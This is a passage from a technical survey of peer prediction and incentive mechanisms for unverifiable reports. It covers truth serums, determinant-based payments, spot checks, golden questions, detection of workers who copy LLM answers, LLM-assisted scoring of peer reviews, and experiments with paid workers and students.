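Suppose many raters look at one item from the batch in which 90% are good. As before, a rater who sees "bad" thinks the item is good with probability 0.69 and expects 62% of the others to say "good". If the item is good, saying "good" scores 0.07 and saying "bad" scores −0.19. If it is bad, "good" scores −1.17 and "bad" scores 0.85, because far more raters say "bad" than predicted. Her expected score is therefore 0.13 for saying "bad" and −0.31 for saying "good", so she does better by reporting what she saw, whereas payment for agreement would have led her to say "good".

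The buyer doesn't use the prior, but the raters must share one and believe that their signals are independent given the item's true state. Kong and Schoenebeck identify two further weaknesses. The proof requires so many raters that no single report affects the shares, and it shows only that no other equilibrium pays more than honesty, so others may pay the same. For example, if the two scores have equal weight, they always add up to zero across all raters, so raters who lie together earn the same on average as honest ones. If predictions have less weight, honest raters earn a positive amount on average, while raters who all say "good" and predict that everyone will say it earn zero.

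Later versions work for small groups. For yes-or-no answers, the robust Bayesian truth serum needs only three raters. It takes the second rater's prediction that an answer will be "good", moves it up if the first rater reports "good" and down by the same amount if she reports "bad", and pays her by scoring the result against the third rater's answer with the quadratic rule. Suppose that the first two raters in the running example both see "good", and the second predicts 0.68. Given both signals, the probability that the third rater sees "good" is 0.76. Reporting "good" moves the prediction to 1, which is closer to 0.76 than the 0.36 that results from reporting "bad", so the first rater's expected score is higher if she reports "good". If the second rater instead saw "bad" and predicted 0.32, the probability is 0.5, and reporting "good" is still better because it moves the prediction to 0.64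 rather than 0.

Kong and Schoenebeck describe a version that extends the robust serum to more than two answers, provided that each rater thinks her own signal makes the same signal more likely for others. Another version lets raters skip the prediction, but it pays the same in every equilibrium. Their own Disagreement Mechanism belongs to the same family.

### A payment for a fixed number of tasks

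With several similar items, the buyer can do without predictions. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, measures the dependence between two raters by the determinant of the table of their joint probabilities. For yes-or-no reports in the two-rater example, it is

0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09

and it is zero if either rater's reports are unrelated to the items. The buyer splits the items into two halves, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each half, and pays the product of the two determinants of counts.

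In Kong's illustration, two raters who tend to disagree have determinants of −6 and −4, and each earns their product, 24. Multiplying two independent estimates makes the expected payment a square, so the buyer doesn't need to know whether the raters' signals tend to agree or disagree. For the same reason, the payment cannot distinguish honest reports from relabeled ones.

A rater who misreports multiplies the determinant by a factor that depends only on her own strategy and has absolute value at most 1. If she calls a fifth of her "bad" items "good", the factor is 0.8 and her expected payment falls to 64% of what she would get by reporting honestly, whatever her peer does. Only relabelings have a factor of absolute value 1. Under Kong's assumptions, honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and no strategy profile gives a higher expected payment than honest reporting by everyone.

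A determinant is a polynomial in the probabilities, so a fixed number of items is enough to estimate it without bias. With C possible answers, the buyer needs 2C items, or four for yes-or-no questions. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) shows more generally that any polynomial measure of dependence that never rises when a rater garbles her reports yields a payment of this kind.

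The determinant can also be zero when graders' reports are informative. In the earlier essay example, graders choose among three grades, but the essays are of only two kinds, weak and strong, so the table of joint probabilities has a determinant of zero. Graders then earn nothing on average whatever they report, whereas Correlated Agreement pays honest graders 0.18. Kong's strict guarantees exclude such cases by requiring a peer with whom the determinant is nonzero.

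Even when the determinant isn't zero, the payment is almost always zero in the smallest batches. If two perfectly accurate graders mark ten essays on a five-point scale, with all grades equally common, they earn 1 in about one of every 680 batches and nothing in the rest.

### When raters see the whole batch

Kong assumes that raters don't communicate and that each uses the same strategy for every item. But a reviewer who sees all her papers at once may avoid rejecting all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, allows reports to depend on the whole batch and finds that honesty is still a best response if the other raters use the same strategy for every item. However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and another strategy profile may pay more. For example, two perfectly accurate raters with four items and an even prior earn 0.25 on average if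 they report honestly, but they earn 1 if both always report "good, bad, good, bad" without looking at the items.

Kong gives each rater the items in a separate random order, which prevents this pattern. Raters can still coordinate by a visible feature of the items, as they can under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

A rater who knows which two items form a half can also save effort on her own by looking at one and reporting the opposite for the other. If her peer is honest, the expected determinant for that half is 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18, the same as if she had looked at both. Kong assumes that getting a signal takes no effort, so doesn't consider this strategy. The buyer can remove the advantage by drawing the halves at random after collecting the reports.

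### The price of knowing less

In the two-rater example with no negative payments, the determinant payment must cost about 3.19 per report to make looking just worthwhile when there are four items, and this cost falls towards 0.87 as the batch grows. The cheapest one-item payment costs 0.378, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's costs 0.656. These figures all assume that the buyer knows how strongly the signals are correlated, because even in a detail-free design the buyer needs to know this to make the payments large enough to cover the effort.

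| Design | What the buyer must know | What it asks of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest one-item payment | The full distribution of signals | One report, and the same prior as the buyer |
| Correlated Agreement | The signs of the correlations | Reports on several similar items |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing about the prior | A report, a prediction of others' answers, and a shared prior |
| Determinant payment | Nothing about the prior | Reports on at least 2C similar items, each treated alike |

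The strongest reason to accept the higher cost is that a wrong prior can reverse the incentives, as it did when the buyer used payments designed for a half-good batch on one that was 90% good. Under the determinant payment, honesty remains best in both batches, even if the raters disagree about the prior. The buyer's knowledge also goes out of date, for example when a new class submits better essays.

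However, raters have to understand the payment well enough to respond to it. A rater can see why a match on a rare answer pays more, but few could check that paying by a product of determinants rewards honesty. In a review of truth serums, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple and intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and apply.

Detail-free payments are also designed on the assumption that the meaning of the answers is already settled. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study raters who form impressions on a continuous scale but can report only one of two answers, so each must choose a cutoff. They show that most equilibria of several well-known payments then disappear. Frongillo adds that the determinant payment is generally not truthful in this setting.

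Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment can give graders a reason to move the line between ratings. Suppose a school wants graders to call the best 10% of essays "excellent", and their impressions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. A grader whose impression is just below the line expects her peer to say "excellent" more often than the peer does in general, so she earns more by saying it too. If everyone else uses the 10% line, she earns the most by calling about a third of the essays "excellent". If everyone does the same, the best share rises to 44%, and it keeps rising until graders call half the essays "excellent". A school that knew how impressions were distributed could adjust the payments to hold the line at 10%. Frongillo and colleagues instead use their results to design a payment with more stable lines, which gives the school more choice about where graders draw them.

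## Mixing ground-truth checks with peer payments

A school that can't mark every essay can usually mark some. A spot check compares a randomly chosen report with the truth, or with the judgment of a trusted evaluator such as a teaching assistant. Suppose the school checks a share p of the reports and pays a flat amount for the rest. Effort then affects a student's pay only on the checked reports, so the effort gain is p times the gain under full checking. In the two-rater example, a check that pays 1 for a correct report has an effort gain of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. To cover the effort cost of 0.1, 0.3p must be at least 0.1, so the school has to check at least a third of the reports.

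Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because nobody's pay depends on anyone else's report. If the checker is less reliable, the school has to check more reports. For example, if the teaching assistant, like the raters, is right only 80% of the time, an honest rater agrees with her 68% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the gain from honesty falls to 0.18 and the school has to check 56% of the reports.

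A larger prize lowers the required checking rate. With a prize of 10 for a correct checked report, checking one report in thirty is enough for a risk-neutral rater, and her average pay from checks is still 0.267. The rate is therefore a useful measure of cost only when something limits the prize, such as a cap on how much peer grading can count toward a course grade.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that, under some conditions, the school must check more reports if it applies a peer prediction payment to the unchecked ones instead of paying a flat amount. This is true even though the flat payment ignores the information in those reports.

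### The cheap-signal argument

As before, students can coordinate on anything they notice at a glance, such as an essay's length. Gao and colleagues assume that:

1. Each rater can observe a cheap signal without effort. All raters see the same one, and it is unrelated to quality.
2. The peer payment is detail-free and works for any group of three or more raters.
3. The prize for passing a check is fixed, and the buyer wants to check as few items as possible, whatever the peer payments cost.
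4. Each rater treats all items alike.
5. Honest reporting must leave every rater at least as well off, after the cost of effort, as any other equilibrium would.

Without checks, no payment can meet the last requirement in every case. Suppose the low-effort signal has the same distribution as the high-effort one, so that raters agree equally often on both and each answer is as common under one as under the other. As with relabeling, a buyer who sees only the reports must pay the same for both, but the honest raters are strictly worse off because they put in more effort.

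Checks can separate the two signals, because only the costly one predicts what the checker will say. Suppose that the school pays for unchecked reports with chance-corrected agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do. If the cheap signal is "good" for half the essays, two raters who report it always match on a shared essay and match half the time across essays. They earn 0.5 on each unchecked report, compared with 0.18 for honest raters. On checked reports they are right half the time. Honesty pays at least as much if

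0.8p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.1 ≥ 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)

which requires p to be at least 0.42/0.62, or about 0.68. That is twice the rate needed with flat pay. The peer payment gives the cheap signal an advantage of 0.32 on every unchecked report, and the checks have to make up for this as well as for the cost of effort. Shrinking the peer payment brings the rate down, but it stays above a third until the peer payment is zero.

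The school could instead check so often that reporting essay length stops being an equilibrium. A rater who looks while everyone else reports length earns nothing on average from unchecked reports, so she expects 0.8p − 0.1, compared with 0.5 if she reports length too. She switches only if p is at least 0.75.

The general theorem applies when reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium, and would pay at least as much as honest reporting, if raters did not mind effort and there were no checks. Adding the peer payment then never lowers the required rate of checks. Gao and colleagues verify the condition for peer payments from a dozen papers, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, Shnayder and colleagues' and the robust Bayesian truth serum. With k possible answers, chance-corrected agreement pays 1 − 1/k to raters who share a balanced low-effort signal, meaning one that gives each answer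 equally often. That is 0.5 for two answers and 0.8 for five, more than raters can earn from any noisy signal. Gao and colleagues argue that raters could always construct a balanced signal, for example by applying an agreed calculation to an item's description.

Few students would do that, and it is unclear whether a large class would settle on the same superficial feature. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown reply, without offering data, that students who combine several superficial features could still arrive at similar estimates.

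That version also allows the low-effort signal to be related to quality, which makes it harder to motivate effort through checks, with or without peer payments. If essay length predicts quality 60% of the time, a checked grader expects to earn only 0.2 more from effort than from reporting length, so the required checking rate rises to 0.5 with flat pay and to 0.81 with chance-corrected agreement. If length predicted quality more than 70% of the time, even checking every report with a prize of 1 would not make the effort worthwhile.

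### When peer payments reduce the need for checks

The result depends heavily on requiring honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. A weaker requirement is only that a rater do best by being honest when the others are. Her peers' reports are then unrelated to essay length, so on each unchecked essay she earns nothing by reporting length and 0.18 by looking. Her gain from effort is 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p), which exceeds 0.1 even with no checks.

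The table gives the share of reports the school must check for each test, at the usual effort cost and at twice that cost.

| Requirement | Cost 0.1, flat pay | Cost 0.1, peer payment | Cost 0.2, flat pay | Cost 0.2, peer payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is an equilibrium | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Honesty pays at least as much as the cheap signal | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Reporting the cheap signal is no longer an equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

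The right row depends on the raters. Strangers who do a few tasks each and never communicate have little reason to expect one another to report essay length, so the first row is reasonable for them. Students who have shared a classroom and developed habits together over several semesters are more likely to end up coordinating, so the lower rows are better for a school that worries about this.

The assumption that all raters see the same low-effort signal matters just as much. If two raters' low-effort signals agree on a share a of the essays, and both answers are equally common, reporting those signals gives a chance-corrected agreement of a − 0.5. Honest raters agree 68% of the time. Even under the best-paid test, peer payments therefore reduce the required rate of checks whenever a is below 0.68, and no checks are needed if a is at most 0.58. If a is above 0.68, Gao and colleagues' conclusion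 holds. A school could estimate a by asking a few students to grade essays after a ten-second glance.

A buyer who can observe the low-effort signal can also remove much of its advantage. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to workers who copy answers from a language model. The buyer asks a model the same questions, then compares raters' reports only across items to which the model gave the same answer. If the buyer's copy of the low-effort signal is exact, raters who report it match every time on both the shared item and the different ones, so they earn zero. Honest raters in the two-rater example still earn 0.18.

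The buyer's model has to closely match the model that raters copy. Suppose the two agree 90% of the time. Copying then earns 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, the same as honesty before the cost of effort. For honesty to earn more after that cost, the two models have to agree about 96% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. After this adjustment, human answers were more strongly correlated with each other than the models' answers were, as long as the buyer and the cheating workers used the same model. Some correlation between the models' answers usually remained. The method can therefore penalize a worker who copies or guesses on some items and answers the others honestly. It isn't guaranteed to penalize a worker who combines her own judgment of an item with the model's, for example by answering "yes" if either judgment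 is "yes". Zhang and colleagues say that detecting arbitrary cheating of this kind may require substantial checking against the truth.

Arranging students in layers also reduces the number of checks. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, staff check the top layer, and each lower layer earns money for agreeing with the one above. The checks give students in the top layer a reason to look, so those in the next layer do best to look as well, and so on down. In the two-rater example, an honest peer above gives a student a gain of 0.18, enough to justify her effort even if staff never check her. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer she is in and trust that the incentives work for those above her.

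### Measuring a peer payment in checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure how well a peer scoring method motivates by its Spot Check Equivalence, the highest checking rate that motivates no better than the method. A value of 1 means the method motivates as well as checking every item, and 0 means it does no better than paying at random.

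"Better" here means that the buyer needs a lower total payment to keep all raters at a chosen level of effort. Xu and colleagues pay by tournament, with each rater earning a fixed amount for every rater she outscores. The payment needed depends on how much a rater's average score rises with her effort, relative to the random variation in her score, and not on the size of the scores. They prove that, when scores are normally distributed and there are many raters, this ratio is proportional to the correlation between raters' scores and the true quality of their reports. The buyer can therefore estimate the equivalence from a dataset with known answers, without simulating raters' incentives.

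The simulation had 50 raters and 500 questions with four possible answers. Each rater answered 50 questions, and five raters answered each question. The error rates came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the answer. A rater with effort 0.6 answered like one of these workers 60% of the time and guessed at random otherwise. At that level, Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking half the questions against the ground truth, while paying for simple agreement did better than checking 60% of them.

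When raters made little effort, every peer method had low equivalence, because each rater's score depended on the reports of peers who were mostly guessing. Correlated Agreement improved as each rater answered more questions, because the buyer could estimate the correlations more accurately, while the performance of simple agreement stayed the same. Kong's determinant payment did poorly because its scores were very noisy.

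Spot Check Equivalence doesn't change with the size of the payment, because it measures effort gains relative to noise. A cruder comparison, which divides the gain from paying for agreement by the gain from checking every report, does change. In the two-rater example, paying 1 for agreement has a gain of 0.18 and checking every report has a gain of 0.3, which would suggest that agreement is equivalent to a checking rate of 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. Doubling the payment for agreement would raise this ratio to 1.2, which would make agreement better than knowing the truth.

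The checking rate equivalent to paying for agreement depends on how the buyer scores unchecked items. Suppose that raters in the two-rater example answer many items and look at all of them. If unchecked items score zero, as in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the equivalent rate is 0.64. A rater's score in this benchmark depends partly on how many of her items the buyer happened to check. Checking the same number of items for every rater removes that noise, and the equivalent rate falls to 0.26. Xu and colleagues treat the score for unchecked items as irrelevant, so their percentages probably overstate how much checking peer payments can replace.

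Xu and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Gao and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues add up payments item by item instead of holding a tournament, fix the prize for passing a check, and assume that lazy raters all see the same low-effort signal. Xu and colleagues also object that the theorem's condition already assumes an equivalence of zero. If effort were free, any positive checking rate would make honesty optimal, but under the condition, raters who receive only the peer payment do at least as well by reporting the low-effort signal.

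The objection is correct, but Gao and colleagues also showed that existing peer payments meet this condition when raters perfectly share a low-effort signal. Whether such a signal exists depends on the raters. Xu and colleagues agree that one may often exist, and give the example of people labeling a language model's answers, who find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

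The simulations leave this problem out, because raters report whatever they see and lazy ones guess independently. This is why simple agreement performs so well in them, although raters who always say "good" can exploit it completely. The equivalence is a good guide when raters work independently and the buyer's main problem is noisy scores, but it doesn't protect a buyer whose raters might coordinate. In tournaments, a rater can also sometimes improve her chance of winning by making her score more variable.

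### Choosing which reports to check

So far the buyer has checked every report with the same probability. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) lets the probability depend on the reports. A checked student receives a prize R if the grade she gave matches the teaching assistant's, and an unchecked student receives nothing. There are two possible grades, and the school knows the prior. The school wants to use the assistant as little as possible while making honesty a dominant strategy.

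A fixed checking rate can fail completely in this setting. In the batch where 90% of the items are good, an honest rater matches an equally accurate assistant 68% of the time, while a rater who always says "good" matches her 74% of the time. No prize can make honesty optimal at any fixed rate. Zarkoob and colleagues show that the best scheme checks the two grades at different rates. With effort cost c, they are

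rate for "good" = (c/R) / [P(bad | bad) − P(bad)]

rate for "bad" = (c/R) / [P(good | good) − P(good)]

where P(bad | bad) is the probability that the assistant sees "bad" when the student did, and P(bad) is the overall frequency of "bad" signals. With a prize of 2.5, the school checks 32% of "good" reports and 91% of "bad" ones. A match on "good" is then worth 0.80 on average and a match on "bad" 2.28, which are the payments in the cheapest one-peer table for this batch. The probability of a check does the work that the size of the payment did there.

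Zarkoob and colleagues give an example in which 80% of submissions are good, everyone is right 90% of the time, and the prize is 25 times the cost of effort. With three graders per submission, the assistant must mark half the submissions under a fixed rate and 18% under the report-sensitive scheme. With ten graders, the report-sensitive scheme requires 23%, because more submissions receive at least one "bad". A school could get much of the saving with a fixed rate by cutting the prize for a matching "good" to about a third of its original size, which would reduce the share it needs to check to 29%. If both grades are equally common, report-sensitive checking saves nothing.

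The best checking rates depend only on a student's own report. Checking more often when all the graders agree doesn't help, because honesty has to be optimal even if the other students haven't read the submission, and then their reports carry no information. The scheme sometimes has the assistant mark a submission but uses the mark for one student and not another. Using it for everyone would mean checking "good" reports more often, which would increase the reward for always saying "good", and the school would have to offset this with more checks elsewhere. These results hold for two grades and a known prior, and Zarkoob and colleagues leave other cases open.

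The buyer can also choose items for which the truth is cheap to establish. Crowdsourcing platforms mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. For raters who compare language models' responses, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using questions whose answers are highly certain. Knowing the answer for certain removes the checker's errors, which in the two-rater example would cut the required rate from 56% to a third. But such questions may be easy, and a rater who can recognize an easy question will make an effort only on those.

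*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also notes that raters can defeat golden questions by colluding. Suppose a third of the items are golden and the raters have shared a list of half of them. One in five of the unlisted items is then golden, so looking at an unlisted item gains a rater only 0.06, and raters who know the list will guess instead. The buyer would have to raise the prize from 1 to 1.67 to make them look again.

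## How human raters respond

The designs so far assume a rater who maximizes her average pay, draws correct inferences from what she sees and can find the equilibrium that pays best. Experimental evidence that these payments make real people more honest is limited and generally weak, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), which reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can verify.

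### A peer prediction game for paid workers

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction payment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a Halloween story in which a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be either of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks the children what they received and pays each of them based on all their claims. The candy is the signal, and because the story states every probability, the players share the designer's prior.

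The experiment had 1,988 players, all of whom had passed a quiz on the rules. In four of the five versions, groups of three or four strangers played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of one another's past claims. Each player earned $1 plus her average reward per round.

| Reward per round | Players | Average if all are honest | Average earned | Where the games ended |
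|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on "M&M's", $1.20 on "gummy bears" | 3 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 46% with everyone always claiming M&M's |
| $1.50 for either match | 3 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 36% with everyone always claiming gummy bears |
| Unanimity made unstable | 4 | 0.90 | 0.87 | Under 5% with a fixed split of three against one |
| Unanimity pays only $0.15 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | Under 2% unanimous |
| Flat $0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Two thirds of players honest in every round |

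At most about 5% of games ended with everyone playing honestly under the first two payments, and none did under the next two. The workers settled on the answers that paid more, although Miller and colleagues had argued that raters would probably settle on honesty because they can rarely communicate and many dislike lying.

Under the first payment, a player who received gummy bears earns more by claiming M&M's if the report she is compared with has more than a 48% chance of being "M&M's". That chance is 34% when the others are honest. But a third of the players claimed M&M's in every round. One such player in a group of three raises the chance to 67% for the other two, who then earn the most by always claiming M&M's too. If the groups formed at random, about 70% of them would contain at least one such player.

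The second payment made the two matches equally valuable, in the hope that players would struggle to coordinate. Many chose gummy bears, which 55% of children receive. In the exit survey, players said they did this deliberately once they realized the others were more likely to have that candy.

The third and fourth payments come from Jurca and Faltings's four-rater designs. They stopped players from all giving the same answer but didn't make them honest. Under the third, more than half the players followed a strategy close to tossing a coin, and the average player earned slightly less than honest play would have paid. The theory predicts behavior in equilibrium, which these players may never have reached because the payment table was too hard to reason about.

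Flat pay looks better than it would in most jobs, because the workers saw their candy without effort. Lehmann expects it to do worse when finding the truth takes work, since it gives workers no reason to do that work. The flat-pay players also played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so the groups differed in more than how they were paid. The instructions presented false claims as acceptable, whereas Kong and colleagues point out that a real surveyor would have a reason to encourage honesty.

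The result is strongest for raters who meet repeatedly and can see one another's answers. It is much weaker evidence about strangers doing a single task, and Shnayder and colleagues cite another 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Zarkoob and colleagues are more cautious about classrooms. They argue that some students will almost surely skip the work, so a school may need payments that keep honesty optimal whatever the others do.

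The game also provides little evidence about how players respond to risk. A bonus that averages 20 rounds is much less risky than a single payment, so even a cautious player had little reason to avoid a gamble in any one round.

### Promising raters that honesty pays

Prelec suggested that a surveyor using the Bayesian truth serum could assure respondents that honesty maximizes their score, instead of explaining the method. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than the payments themselves.

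Promising people that honesty pays often makes their answers more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity. People who really had to donate gave 44%, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the promise, the hypothetical answer fell to 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was binding and 81% when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no effect on answers about health and well-being, where people may have had little reason to lie.

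These studies test whether people believe the promise that honesty earns the most, and a surveyor could make that promise without computing any scores. The promise can be false, because it holds only if the other respondents are honest and the theory's assumptions are met. Lehmann mentions one study in which telling the truth did not maximize respondents' expected rewards. Workers who answer many surveys may eventually stop believing the promise.

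One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the payment. Respondents reported which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones. They saw their truth-serum scores after each answer but were not assured that honest answers would score better. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognize fewer invented names. This suggests that people can learn from the scores alone, though the evidence comes from one experiment.

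Forecasting studies have looked at effort as well as honesty. Karger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. Some received flat pay, some were paid by a proper scoring rule, and the rest earned more the closer they came to the forecasts of a separate group of proven forecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the flat-pay group. It was slightly less accurate than the scoring-rule group, but that difference was not statistically significant. It spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the scoring-rule group. Lehmann objects that ordinary people probably treat expert forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups of equals, each predicting the other's forecasts, might behave differently.

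Mandal and colleagues (2020) tested a mixture of Correlated Agreement and proper scoring on Mechanical Turk forecasters. Lehmann gives the study little weight because the average error in every group was higher than random guessing would produce, and because the payments were based on comparing workers with forecasters from an earlier tournament, who already had an incentive to be accurate.

### Students who grade one another

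Li and colleagues cite the failure of the classical rules at peer grading as their motivation, but they don't measure it. The quadratic rule would fail there because it gives students little reward for reading. Suppose marks average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A student who always reports 0.8 without reading earns 0.99 on average, so even a perfect reading adds only 0.01. The new V-shaped rule would add about 0.05. Their argument for the new rule is a theorem about a student who responds to expected pay. An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning students in a class to the two rules and measuring how carefully they read.

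Students graded on a curve may also have a reason to grade badly on purpose, because every mark a classmate loses helps them. In a survey of 549 students at an Indian technical institute, 49% expected classmates to mark harshly for this reason. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) presents a scheme called PEQA for such students. Staff secretly mark some of the papers each student grades, and the scheme uses these to estimate how harsh and how erratic the student is. It corrects the student's other marks for harshness, gives less weight to erratic graders, and rewards each grader for how much their marks improve the accuracy of the final scores.

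An experiment in a programming course compared PEQA with the common practice of taking the median of the peer marks. The median session had 27 students and no reward for grading, and the PEQA session had 42 students. Students graded a quiz in three rounds. The top quarter by total score earned 650 rupees, and the next three quarters earned 450, 250 and 50 rupees.

| | Median | PEQA |
|---|---|---|
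| Marks withheld by graders in round 1 | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Marks withheld by graders in round 2 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Marks withheld by graders in round 3 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Final scores below the true score in round 3, on average | 14.8% | −1.2% |

Students graded fairly for two rounds and then marked down heavily in the last one, when their classmates could no longer retaliate. They did so equally under both schemes, but PEQA gave more accurate final scores because it subtracted the harshness. This fits the design, in which harshness neither helps nor hurts a grader, though students who understood that would have had no reason to grade harshly.

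The samples are small. In the third round the median gave 4 of 27 students too low a score, while PEQA gave 1 of 41 a wrong score. Chakraborty and colleagues also call the difference in regrading requests (4 of 27 against 3 of 41) statistically significant, but chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. Their most useful result for spot checks is that the tests detected no difference between how students graded the secretly marked papers and how they graded the others, since the theory of random checks requires students to grade both the same way.

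### Whether the scores follow good work

A payment can be fair on average and still be unfair to individual raters. In the two-rater example, a rater who looks at the item matches an honest peer 68% of the time, and one who guesses matches 50% of the time. If each grades five items, the guesser gets more matches than the honest rater about 18% of the time and ties with her another 21%. With 50 items each, the guesser gets more matches only about 2% of the time, but most students grade far fewer than 50 papers.

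Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, applied several payments to three million peer assessments from the edX course platform. They measured how much the scores varied, how strongly each payment rewarded effort, and what happened when graders coordinated on signals that carry little information. The assessments are real, but the students who wrote them were not responding to these payments. The simulated Spot Check Equivalence figures have the same limit. Both kinds of study can show that a payment is too noisy to motivate anyone, but not that people would respond to a payment that passes this test.

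### Scoring what a reviewer writes

A student learns more from writing a review than from filling in a rubric, but a scoring rule needs a probability. A teacher could ask a language model to grade the student's review by comparing it with the instructor's. Such grades are not guaranteed to be proper, so a student may be able to raise her expected score by inventing criticisms.

Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline's *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses the language model only to read. As *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* describes the method, it has four steps:

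1. The model reads all the instructor's reviews for one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case is missing".
2. For each instructor review and each point, it answers whether the review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. These answers serve as the truth, and the share of reviews that agree with a point serves as its prior.
3. It answers the same questions about the student's review.
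4. A proper scoring rule compares the two sets of answers, and counts silence on a point as a report of the prior.

Suppose the base case is missing from 20% of submissions and the method uses the V-shaped rule. Claiming that it is missing then pays 1 if the claim is right and 0.375 if it isn't, the same as the earlier bet on "fail". A student who invents the claim expects 0.5, which is what she would earn by saying nothing, so she gains nothing on average. The rule remains proper for whatever points are on the list, so a poor list doesn't break this guarantee, but misreading a review can.

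The guarantee assumes that a student either knows a point for certain or knows nothing about it, which matched the reviews in the dataset. A student may instead have only a hunch. If reading raises her belief that the base case is missing from 20% to 30%, she expects 0.56 from claiming it is missing and 0.5 from saying nothing, so she does best to make a claim she thinks is probably false.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* keeps these steps but chooses the proper scoring rule whose scores have the lowest mean squared error against an instructor's scores for the same reviews. Each point has its own small table of payments, and the total is an average over points. Properness puts linear limits on the payments, so finding the best rule is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably.

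Suppose students grading a proof either claim that the base case is missing or stay silent. Their instructor habitually gives 1 for a correct claim and 0.5 for anything else, including a false claim. These scores are not proper, because students who invent the claim earn 0.6 on average and those who stay silent earn 0.5. If half the students catch a real omission and an eighth of those grading sound proofs make a false claim, the closest proper rule the search finds is as follows.

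| Review and truth | Share of reviews | Instructor's score | Closest proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claim | 10% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| False claim | 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Silent, base case missing | 10% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Silent, base case present | 70% | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Nearly all of the change is a penalty for false claims, which is what the instructor had left out.

On peer-grading data, the fitted rules matched the reference scores better than the rules in *ElicitationGPT*, in both squared error and correlation. But a rule that matches an instructor's scores doesn't necessarily reward effort. If an instructor gave every review nine out of ten, the search would arrive at a constant payment, which fits perfectly and is proper but gives students no reason to read the work they review. Averaging over points also weakens the incentive when a single reading informs a student's answers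 on all of them, as in the ten-criterion rubric. The tests used reviews that students had already written, so they don't show how students would write if their grades depended on the rule.

Lu and colleagues (2024) compare the written reports of several peers without using the instructor's review. The method of Miller and colleagues can be applied to text if a language model supplies the forecast. The model uses one student's review to estimate how likely each point is to appear in another student's review of the same work, and a scoring rule pays the first student for that forecast.

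Suppose again that 20% of submissions lack the base case, and that a student who reads one of them notices three times in four. Under the logarithmic rule, a student who notices the omission expects −0.56 if she mentions it and −2.35 if she doesn't. A student who hasn't read the submission expects −0.51 if she says nothing and −1.22 if she invents the omission. Reading and reporting honestly earns −0.24 on average. But two students who both write "looks good" without reading still earn more than that, at −0.05 each. Students who paste in reviews from the same language model would also agree with each other.

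### Paying for rankings

Developers train language models partly on preference labels, which annotators produce by ranking several answers to the same prompt. There is often no correct ranking to check against. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose paying annotators for agreeing with a peer on the order of each pair of answers. An annotator who ranks three answers makes three comparisons. For each, she gains a point if the peer put the two answers in the same order and loses a point if the peer reversed them. The total is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are.

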